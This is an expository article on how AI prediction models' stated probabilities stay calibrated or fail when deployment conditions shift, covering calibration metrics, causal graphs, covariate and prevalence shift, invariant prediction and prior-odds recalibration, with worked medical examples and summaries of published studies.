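# Keeping an AI system's stated confidence reliable after deployment conditions change

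## Calibration, environments and causal graphs

Many AI systems attach a probability to what they predict. A medical model, for example, might put a patient's chance of illness at 0.9. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 90% of the patients given 0.9 turn out to be ill. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give an example of a model used in two hospitals. Among patients given 0.9, 85% are ill in the first hospital and 95% in the second. If equal numbers of these patients from each hospital are pooled, exactly 90% are ill. The model then appears calibrated at 0.9, even though it overestimates these patients' risk in the first hospital and underestimates it in the second.

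Calibration is a property of a model and a population together, so it can't be determined from the model alone. This matters because people act on probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and being without it in the rain has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) for carrying it and 0.9 × p for leaving it at home, so carrying it is optimal whenever p is at least 0.1. Gopalan and Hu prove that if you have only a calibrated forecast to go on, you can do no better than apply this rule as if the forecast were the true probability. The same holds for any other decision and any other losses, but the guarantee requires the forecast to be calibrated.

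An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the neural networks of that time made fewer errors than earlier ones but were worse calibrated, and that a simple correction after training mostly fixed the calibration. But a correction fitted at one hospital can fail at the next, and so can the model itself.

### What calibration leaves out

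X denotes the inputs, Y the outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not) and f(X) the model's probability that Y = 1. The model is calibrated if E[Y | f(X) = p] = p for every value p that it gives, where E[ ] stands for an average. Pointwise correctness is a stronger property, which requires that f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) for every input x.

Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a group of patients, half of them smokers with a true risk of 0.9 and half non-smokers with a true risk of 0.3. The average risk is 0.6, so the model is calibrated, and its number is right for nobody in the group. In medical statistics the two properties go by other names. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, call the first "moderate" and the second "strong" calibration. They think the strong kind is unrealistic, since the model would need the right form, with every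 nonlinear effect and interaction in place, and they advise developers to aim for the moderate kind. (There is ground in between, such as multicalibration, which asks for calibration inside many subgroups at once.)

Calibration alone is also very easy to achieve. If 40% of patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor tell who is ill. Forecasters call this the climatological forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. For a yes-or-no outcome, sharpness is how far the probabilities move away from the average rate and so distinguish between cases. Sharpness is also useless by itself, since it depends only on the forecasts, and a model that assigns 0 and 1 at random is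 extremely sharp even though its forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change. But even the women at extreme risk would then fall below the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery.

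### Ten patients, scored by hand

A scoring rule is a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happened. It is proper if the average penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, in 1950, and McCarthy stated the general concept in 1956. For a forecast p and an outcome y, the two most common rules are:

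- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Log loss: −log(p) if y = 1, and −log(1 − p) if y = 0

In both cases you average over all patients. The expected calibration error (ECE), by contrast, measures only calibration. To compute it, you sort the cases into bins by their forecast, take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

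In an example with ten patients, a model gives five of them a 0.9 probability of being ill, and three of those five are ill. It gives the other five a probability of 0.2, and one of them is ill.

The gap is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, and each group is half the data, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the first group adds 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 and the second adds 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80. The total is 2.45, or 0.245 per patient. The log loss (with natural logarithms) totals 4.92 for the first group and 2.50 for the second, which averages 0.742 per patient. For the AUC, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. The model ranks 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 wrong. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, the AUC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

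The table compares this with two other forecasts for the same patients. One gives every patient the average rate, and the other keeps the model's two groups but corrects the 0.9 to 0.6.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.742 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.71 |

The ECE does not distinguish between the last two rows, though one of them is useless to a doctor. The Brier score does, and it is slightly worse for the original model than for the useless forecast, because the model's overconfidence raises its score slightly more than its ranking lowers it. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reviews a decomposition that shows both amounts: score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much the correction lowers the score (0.245 −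 0.200 = 0.045). Discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecast scores than the average rate (0.240 − 0.200 = 0.040), so here it is a difference in Brier score, not an AUC. Uncertainty is the score of the average rate, 0.240.

A recalibration method can lower calibration error while making a classifier less accurate. Resin reexamined one such method for image classifiers, which its proposers had recommended based on a calibration metric alone. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, the method cut the miscalibration term from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths), but the Brier score more than doubled and the share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

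The ECE can also change sharply when the forecasts barely change. Gopalan and Hu take two equally common cases, one that always has the outcome and one that never does. A model that gives 0.5 to both is perfectly calibrated. Changing the forecasts to 0.501 for the first case and 0.499 for the second makes both more accurate, but raises the exact ECE from 0 to 0.499. Grouping forecasts into bins can hide this problem but doesn't solve it. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the measured error is 0, while with an even number they fall in separate bins and the error is 0.499 again. A reported ECE therefore depends partly on the choice of bins, and small differences between two models or two hospitals may mean little.

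### Environments and arrows

An environment is a setting with its own distribution of data: a hospital, a year, a type of task. The letter E, without brackets, stands for which environment a case comes from. To say what changes between environments it helps to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Wald and colleagues use lung cancer as their example, and their graph looks roughly like this:

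- E → smoking → cancer → infection visible on the X-ray
- E → technician's mark on the X-ray ← cancer

Hospitals differ in how many of their patients smoke and in how their technicians mark X-rays, but not in what smoking does to lungs or how cancer shows up on an X-ray. The most important feature of the graph is that it has no arrow directly from E to cancer. If it had one, the link between the inputs and cancer could be arbitrarily different in a new hospital.

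An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Causal graphs differ from ordinary predictive models in representing interventions. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) cite the correlation between storks and births. The number of storks may help predict a region's birth rate, but releasing more storks will not raise it. In a causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise. An intervention replaces one of these functions and leaves the rest unchanged.

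Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. The graph implies these independences because each variable is independent of everything upstream of it once you know its direct causes. So if you know whether a patient smokes, learning the name of the hospital doesn't help you predict whether the patient has cancer. This stays true if you also know whether the X-ray shows an infection.

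It stops being true when you add the technician's mark. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have cancer in both hospitals. In the first, technicians mark 80% of the X-rays with cancer and 10% of the others, so 16 of the 24 marked patients have cancer, or 67%. In the second, they mark 30% of all X-rays, whether or not the patient has cancer, so 20% of the marked patients have it. A model that learned to trust the mark in the first hospital will be badly overconfident in the second. Wald and colleagues call an input like the mark spurious, and they use calibration in several environments at once to detect such inputs.

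The other arrows can be expected to stay the same if, as Schölkopf and colleagues assume, the mechanism, P(effect | cause), contains no information about how common the cause is, P(cause). A change in one is then no reason to expect a change in the other. A hospital in a town of heavy smokers sees different patients, but smoke affects each lung as it does anywhere else. The assumption applies only from cause to effect. By Bayes' rule, P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / P(effect), so P(cause | effect) generally changes when the cause becomes more or less common.

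This is a working assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. It implies that extra unlabeled examples of X should not help a model learn P(Y | X) if X causes Y, but might help if Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against results from three earlier studies and found support for it. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results for language tasks. But all of these results concern learning within one dataset, so they give little evidence about whether two particular hospitals share a mechanism.

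For the assumption to hold, the model must also include the right variables. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) gives the example of a model from general practice that predicts heart disease over ten years from age and diabetes, and is then used in a diabetes clinic. If the clinic's patients have had diabetes for longer and the model has no input for that, patients with the same inputs have different risks in the two places, even though the biology is the same.

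### Three kinds of shift

You can write the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and outcome Y as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y). The standard names for distribution shifts depend on which of these factors changes.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The diabetes clinic is an example, provided that age and diabetes are enough. In a prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Van Amsterdam's example is a model that detects strokes from brain scans and moves from an ordinary hospital to a stroke centre. Strokes are more common there, but they look the same on the scan. In a conditional shift, P(Y | X) changes, as with the technicians' marks.

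A prevalence shift normally also changes P(Y | X), by Bayes' rule, so strictly it is a conditional shift too. The label "conditional shift" is most useful for changes in P(Y | X) that a change in prevalence cannot explain.

The kind of shift to expect depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when the model predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal when it predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, since the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In medicine, van Amsterdam suggests, prognosis is mostly causal and diagnosis mostly anticausal. If only the distribution of the cause changes, causal prediction faces a covariate shift and anticausal prediction a prevalence shift. In a third case, neither variable causes the other. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers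 and lung cancer, so a change in how many people smoke will generally alter both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) for a model that predicts cancer from yellow fingers.

### Invariant causal prediction

Economists in the 1940s discussed the idea that causal relations survive changes elsewhere in a system, which they called autonomy. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) added a way to work back from this stability to the causes. If the outcome given all its direct causes has the same distribution in every environment, then you can look for sets of inputs with that property and learn something about the causes.

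Their method tests each possible set of inputs to see whether the outcome given those inputs behaves the same in all environments. It discards the sets that fail and reports the inputs shared by all the remaining sets. With high probability, these are all direct causes. One of their examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied much more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so it was not stable by itself. After taking into account the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene remains a possible cause.

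If a set of inputs passes because its relation to the outcome really is invariant, a model that gives the true probability of the outcome given those inputs is calibrated in every one of the environments. The method requires that nothing intervene on the outcome itself, and the basic version also requires that no hidden variable influence it. The environments have to differ, because if they are all the same, every set passes. The method is also too cautious. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* that the sets that pass often have no inputs in common, so the method returns none. The number of sets to test also doubles with each new input, which is a serious problem for the gene data, which has 6,169 inputs.

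## When only the causes of the outcome shift

Calibration is easiest when a model's inputs are all causes of the outcome and the environments differ only in how common those causes are. This is a covariate shift, and its causal graph is E → X → Y, where E is the environment, X the inputs and Y the outcome, with no direct arrow from E to Y.

Piccininni and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, argued from two simple examples that clinical models should transport better if they predict from causes. Van Amsterdam turned the idea into a theorem about calibration. It has three assumptions:

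- P(Y | X) is the same in the source and the target.
- The model is pointwise correct in the source, so f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) for every input x that can occur there.
- Every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. In other words, the target's support lies inside the source's.

Under these three assumptions, the model is calibrated in the target. Any input x that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, by the third assumption. By the second, f(x) equals the true risk at x in the source, and by the first, that risk is the same in the target. The model is therefore pointwise correct in the target, so every target case given a probability of p has a true risk of p. The share of these cases with the outcome is the average of their true risks, which is also p.

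Van Amsterdam's own proof averages the gap |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)| over the target's inputs. The gap is zero for every one of them, so the average is zero however common each input is. (The printed proof has one implication backwards: it infers that an input can occur in the target because it can occur in the source. The argument needs the converse, which the theorem does assume.)

A more important mismatch is that the paper defines perfect calibration in the usual, weaker way, but the theorem and its proof use pointwise correctness. The theorem would be false under the weaker definition.

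### Two groups and a constant forecast

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, one with a 0.2 risk of some outcome and the other with a 0.8 risk. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, because half the population has the outcome. In a new environment, the second group makes up 90% of the population. Nobody's risk has changed, but the share with the outcome is now 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and the model still predicts 0.5. A model that predicted 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second would stay calibrated for any mix of the two.

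Both models would pass a calibration check in the source, so the check can't tell you which one will survive the move. What matters is how much the true risk varies among cases that get the same probability. Write η(x) for the true risk P(Y = 1 | X = x) and w(x) for the density ratio, which is how much more likely input x is in the target than in the source. Then

E_target[Y | f(X) = p] = p + Cov(w(X), η(X) | f(X) = p) / E[w(X) | f(X) = p],

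where the covariance and the average on the right are those of the source, and the model is calibrated there. The covariance is positive if the cases that become more common are riskier than the others with the same forecast. In the example, w is 0.2 for the first group and 1.8 for the second, so the covariance is 0.24, the average weight is 1, and the result is again 0.74. If a shift changes only how many cases get each probability, and not the mix of cases behind it, the covariance is zero and even the weaker kind of calibration survives. (Multicalibration repairs the example by requiring calibration inside each group as well.)

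The theorem requires a model to be pointwise correct, which a real clinical model is unlikely to be. A clinical model that predicts from causes will therefore stay only approximately calibrated, and its calibration will be worse the more it has averaged over differences in patients' risk.

The theorem does not guarantee that discrimination stays the same either. In the example, the AUC of the model that gives 0.2 and 0.8 falls from 0.80 on the equal mix to 0.64 when the second group makes up 90%, because most pairs of a positive and a negative case now come from the same group and get the same score. Van Amsterdam found the same pattern in a simulation of screening, general practice and hospital care, where a prognostic model's calibration held but its AUC changed. He concludes that a change in AUC alone does not justify refitting a model that predicts from causes, but that a marked change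 in its calibration should be investigated.

### Importance weighting

Even if a model is not correct everywhere, under covariate shift you can estimate how well it will do in the target without any outcomes from there. For any loss ℓ, such as the Brier score,

E_target[ℓ(Y, f(X))]
= Σₓ P_target(x) Σ_y P(y | x) ℓ(y, f(x))
= Σₓ P_source(x) w(x) Σ_y P(y | x) ℓ(y, f(x))
= E_source[w(X) ℓ(Y, f(X))].

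The first step uses the assumption that P(y | x) is the same in both environments. The second replaces P_target(x) with P_source(x) × w(x), by the definition of the density ratio. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. So you can weight each source case by w(x) and then average. This method, called importance weighting, needs outcomes from the source but only inputs from the target, which are often much easier to get.

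In the two-group example, a constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcomes. When the source data are weighted by 0.2 and 1.8, the best constant forecast is 0.74, which scores 0.192, while the correct model scores 0.16. Applying the same weights to the outcomes at each forecast level shows how well calibrated the model will be in the target setting.

Weighting can also be used in training, where it matters most for models too simple to be correct everywhere, because it makes them fit best where the target's cases are. With enough data, a model flexible enough to learn the true risks would reach the same answer with or without weighting.

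The identity fails if some inputs can occur in the target but not in the source, because w(x) would then require dividing by zero. Suppose 20% of the target's patients belong to a third group that the source lacks. The weighted source data describe only the other 80%. The third group's risk could be anything from 0 to 1, so the target's overall rate stays uncertain by 20 percentage points however much source data you collect. A model can still produce a number for these patients, but it has to extrapolate. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) states that its results on causal predictors have the same limit, since learning outside the training support needs further assumptions, which the paper does not supply.

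A small overlap between source and target is nearly as bad as none. If only 10 of 1,000 source patients belong to a group that makes up 90% of the target, each of the 10 gets a weight of 90, and together they account for 90% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 12 unweighted ones.

### Causes that the model leaves out

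The theorem also breaks if a cause missing from the model shifts between environments. Call the missing cause U. The risk given the inputs that the model does have is

P_E(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σᵤ P(Y = 1 | x, u) P_E(u | x).

Even if the first factor on the right is the same everywhere, the left side changes when U becomes more or less common among patients with the same x. In van Amsterdam's diabetes example, the missing cause is how long a patient has had diabetes. Suppose the risk of heart disease is 0.1 for recent cases and 0.3 for long-standing ones. The correct prediction is then 0.2 in a general practice where half the patients are long-standing cases, and 0.28 in a clinic where 90% are. Weighting cannot fix this, because all of these patients have the same x. Leaving out U in effect turns the path E → U → Y into an arrow from E to Y.

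The inputs therefore have to be causes of the outcome, and they have to include every cause that shifts in a way the other inputs don't capture.

### A simulation of cognitive impairment

Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, tested the theory in simulations where they controlled the causes. They started with data from 1,737 participants in a North American study of Alzheimer's disease and drew a causal graph from the medical literature, adding 13 arrows after checking the graph against the data. They fitted equations to the graph and used them to generate artificial patients. Each of the 10,000 runs had 10,000 patients for training, 10,000 for a test in the same setting, and 10,000 for each of four new settings.

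Two of the new settings had younger patients, with mean ages of 35 and 65 instead of about 73. In a third, the share of patients with APOE ε4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, fell from 46.9% to 5%. In the last, Fehr and colleagues changed the equation that produces tau, a protein in the spinal fluid and one of the direct causes of impairment in their graph. They compared models that used only direct causes, only direct effects (such as brain volumes and a cognitive test score), all the variables, or just age, sex and APOE ε4.

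The main calibration measure was the Integrated Calibration Index, the average gap between the predicted probability and a smoothed estimate of the observed frequency. When the mean age fell to 35, the index for logistic regression worsened by 0.009 with direct causes as predictors, 0.031 with all variables and 0.300 with direct effects. The AUC of the model based on effects fell by only 0.02, so checking discrimination alone would barely have revealed that its probabilities had become badly miscalibrated. Its AUC even rose by 0.03 both when the mean age was 65 and when the tau equation changed.

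Models based on age, sex and APOE ε4 stayed calibrated in the other settings but lost calibration in the setting where tau changed, because tau, a direct cause of the outcome, was not among their inputs. For logistic regression with all the direct causes, including tau, the median change in calibration was 0.000.

Using direct causes as inputs did not help every kind of model equally. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, were already less well calibrated in the original setting, and their calibration changed noticeably in the new settings even with direct causes. After tuning, random forests in the tau setting did at least as well with effects (a loss of 0.019) as with causes (0.032). This is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover models that are wrong to begin with. In the age setting, most patients are also outside the age range of the training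 data. The original study enrolled people aged 55 to 90, while the new patients have a mean age of 35 with a standard deviation of 10, so only about 2% would be over 55. Logistic regression probably still did well there because the simulated relationships were linear, which made its linear extrapolation correct.

The simulation provides little evidence about real hospitals because the artificial patients were generated to follow the assumed graph. Some of them were also unrealistic. In the fitted equations, age slightly lowered the chance of impairment, and the population with a mean age of 35 still had a 68.3% rate of cognitive impairment. The gap between causes and effects also depends on the shift, and was only 0.008 in the APOE ε4 setting.

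### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) instead used real data from 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains (the paper's word for environments). The income task, for example, held out New England, and the high blood pressure task held out people who were overweight or obese.

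For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort the features. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to be influenced by it. "Arguably causal" features include these and others whose influence on the outcome is plausible or could run both ways. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 were arguably causal. For deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 were causal. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets, chose among them by accuracy in the training domains, and tested them in the new domain.

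Models that used all the features had the best accuracy, within statistical error, in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new one. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for models that used only causal features, and in 7 tasks it was significantly larger. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all 5 tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test this. Training methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than ordinary methods on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, found causes in only one of the 6 tasks where it could run.

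One exception was the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy at new schools improved when the models were not given the skill the question tested, even though that skill is clearly a cause of success. Nastl and Hardt note that the distribution of tested skills differs a lot between schools, but they do not explain the result. Poor overlap is one possible explanation, if some skills were rare at the schools in the training data.

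These results count against the idea that causal features make models more useful in new places, but they don't test the theorem, because Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy, not calibration. Accuracy can change while calibration stays perfect. For example, a model that correctly gives two groups risks of 0.1 and 0.4 predicts "no" for everyone. Its accuracy is 75% on an equal mix of the groups and 63% when the second group makes up 90%, yet it's perfectly calibrated in both. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models based on causal features did essentially predict the more common outcome for everyone. Their accuracy doesn't show whether they were well calibrated. It does show that they told cases apart poorly, and good calibration would not make up for that.

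Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why using all the features works. If all the domains are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all of them, and standard methods often come close to it on this kind of data. When the weights depend only on the inputs, the change is again covariate shift, with all the features in place of the causes.

### Replies from the causal side

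The main reply is that these datasets did not meet the theory's assumptions. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. The relations that changed most included those of many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while the relations of many other features hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or hidden variables were affecting the relations. Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model using all the features did better than the model using only the causal feature when the non-causal relations stayed the same, and worse when they changed sign.

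Nastl and Hardt would accept much of this. They write that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. But they expect supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods do better, and a simulation doesn't meet that demand. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, object that many benchmarks couldn't show such an advantage, because it appears only if the spurious relation reverses or becomes weak enough in the new environment. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but if such changes are rare in practice, that is also a reason not to sacrifice much to protect against them.

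Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, offer a more specific explanation based on hidden causes. They consider a hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome and is distributed differently in each environment. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome may still carry information about this variable. They prove that adding such features reduces how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the model's inputs are known. In the diabetes example, a record of old prescriptions could show how long a patient has been ill, even though the record itself causes nothing. Using Nastl and Hardt's feature sets and a standard tree-based method, they report accuracies in new environments of 69.9% for causal features, 76.7% for arguably causal ones and 77.0% for all features. They too measured accuracy, but their argument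 applies to calibration because it concerns whether P(Y | X) stays the same.

Some evidence from real data supports using causal knowledge, when models treat it as a guide and not as a strict filter. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that uses an approximate causal graph to help construct new features. On US census data, models built this way kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival method that relied on correlations did worse than the raw features. These results again concern predictive performance, and the comparison is with other ways of constructing features.

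### Choosing among several stable sets

Inputs other than direct causes can often have a stable relation to the outcome too. In the lung cancer graph of Wald and colleagues, for example, smoking alone is a stable set of inputs, and so is smoking together with a visible infection.

Suppose 20% of the smokers have cancer, and an infection is visible in 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the others. A model that uses only smoking status gives every smoker a 0.2 probability of cancer. A model that also uses infection gives 0.6 to smokers with a visible infection and 0.1 to the rest. Both are calibrated for smokers in every hospital, but the second is sharper, and its Brier score among smokers is 0.12 instead of 0.16. Restricting a model to causes would lose this sharpness without making its calibration more reliable.

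The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two rules for choosing which inputs to include in a clinical model. One keeps only the direct causes of the outcome, while the other keeps the Markov blanket, the set of inputs that makes all the others redundant once it is known. In the lung cancer example, the Markov blanket includes the technician's mark, so it gives the best predictions within one hospital but can fail in another.

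Kühne and colleagues study an intermediate set of inputs, the stable blanket. It leaves out any effect of the outcome that the environment acts on directly, and everything downstream of such an effect, but keeps the other inputs that carry information about the outcome. Here those are smoking and infection. They prove that for any given change in the environment, the ideal predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as good as the one based on direct causes, under any strictly proper scoring rule. But you have to know which effects the next environment will alter. If a new hospital has a scanner that shows infections more clearly, infection is no longer a stable input, though smoking still is.

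Finding stable sets from data alone is computationally hard. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even deciding whether two environments share a useful stable set is NP-hard for linear models. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this efficiently in every case, so the long search in invariant causal prediction reflects the difficulty of the problem, not just a flaw in the method.

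Gu and colleagues also question whether full stability is worth the lost information. In their example, a model has to tell cows from camels in photographs. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another. A stable model ignores the background because the match rate varies between environments. Ignoring it is best if the match might vanish or reverse, but discards useful information if the background will keep matching in more than half of the pictures.

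They therefore propose a method with a setting that moves gradually from the most predictive model to the causal one. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) do something similar with two training environments in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*. Their model minimizes the worst squared error over all shifts up to a size determined by the setting. Both methods limit how wrong the predictions can be on average, but they don't guarantee calibration. A model that gives the background half its former weight still depends on a relation that varies, so its probabilities can be too high in one environment and too low in another.

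## When the outcome becomes more or less common

In most diagnosis, a model predicts an illness (Y) from the symptoms it causes (X), so the causal graph is E → Y → X, where E is the hospital. If hospitals differ only in the share of their patients who are ill, moving the model from one to another is a pure prevalence shift, which changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y).

Suppose a lung disease leaves a shadow on the scans of 80% of the patients who have it, and 20% of the other patients have a similar shadow. At a screening centre, 20 of every 100 patients are ill. Of these, 16 have the shadow, and so do 16 of the 80 healthy patients, so the right probability of disease for a patient with a shadow is 0.5. For a patient without one, it is 4/68, or about 0.06. At a hospital where half the patients are ill, 40 ill patients and 10 healthy ones out of every 100 have the shadow. The right probabilities there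 are 0.8 with a shadow and 0.2 without, even though the disease looks the same on scans at both sites.

### Why a fixed model can't be calibrated in both places

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Write π for the prevalence. By Bayes' rule, P(Y = 1 | x) = P(x | Y = 1) × π / P(x), and P(Y = 0 | x) = P(x | Y = 0) × (1 − π) / P(x). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(x):

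P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. A prevalence shift changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio. The shadow has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in both places, but the prior odds are 0.25 at the screening centre and 1 at the hospital.

A model that always gives the same forecast for the same scan therefore can't be right in both. To see that even calibration is out of reach, let m₁ be the model's average forecast for ill patients and m₀ its average forecast for healthy ones. Neither depends on the prevalence. The average forecast for everyone is π m₁ + (1 − π) m₀, and if the model is calibrated this must equal the share of patients who are ill:

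π m₁ + (1 − π) m₀ = π

If a model is calibrated, its average score equals the prevalence π, so πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀ = π, where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of ill and healthy patients. When m₁ and m₀ stay fixed as prevalence changes, both sides are linear in π, so if they are equal at two prevalences, they are equal at all of them. Setting π = 0 gives m₀ = 0, and setting π = 1 gives m₁ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a model calibrated at two prevalences must give every ill patient a 1 and every healthy patient a 0. A model that gives the correct probability for every input in the source stays calibrated when the inputs are causes of the outcome, but here that isn't enough to keep it calibrated.

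Discrimination, by contrast, doesn't change under a pure prevalence shift. Van Amsterdam proves this for sensitivity, specificity and AUC, provided that both environments contain some ill and some healthy patients. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whose forecast is above some threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whose forecast isn't. Each is calculated within only one of the two groups, so the size of the groups doesn't affect it.

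### Correcting the forecasts

If you know the outcome's prevalence before and after the change, you can correct each forecast by multiplying its odds by the new prior odds divided by the old ones. If prevalence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the prior odds rise from 0.25 to 1, so the factor is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A forecast of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 4, so the corrected probability is 4/5 = 0.8. With more than two classes, you multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1.

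The correction can be very large. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study, where researchers pick equal numbers of people with and without a disease. If a model trained on such data reports a 0.9 probability of disease, but only 1% of the people it is later used on have the disease, the right probability is about 0.08.

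The correction also requires less of the model than the theorem for causal inputs does. If a yes-or-no model is calibrated in the source, the correction makes it calibrated in the target, even if it is not pointwise correct. This is because a forecast is a function of X, so its distribution among the ill and among the healthy also stays fixed, and the odds formula applies to forecasts as it does to scans.

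Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested how changes in class frequency affect calibration on 30 medical image tasks. They checked the models on balanced data and then on sets where the most common class was up to 10 times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling, the most popular recalibration method, did not solve the problem. It divides the model's log-odds by a constant, so it cannot change a forecast of 0.5, which has log-odds of 0. When Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class and weighted the calibration data to match the new prevalences, calibration error stayed close to 0. The loss from wrong decisions fell by 25% on average.

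Few researchers seem to recalibrate. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers that had used the same datasets since 2020 explicitly mentioned recalibration.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

A hospital may know its prevalence from medical records. If it doesn't, the model's forecasts for the new patients contain information about the prevalence, but averaging them gives the wrong answer. In the lung example, half the hospital's patients get a forecast of 0.5 and the other half get 0.06, so the average is 0.28, while the true prevalence is 0.5.

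The oldest method uses the model's error rates. Suppose the model flags every patient with a shadow. In the source it flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and under a pure prevalence shift those rates carry over. At the hospital it flags half of all patients, so

0.5 = 0.8 π + 0.2 (1 − π),

which gives π = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. With k classes this becomes a system of k linear equations, which you solve by inverting the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model predicts each class when each class is the true one.

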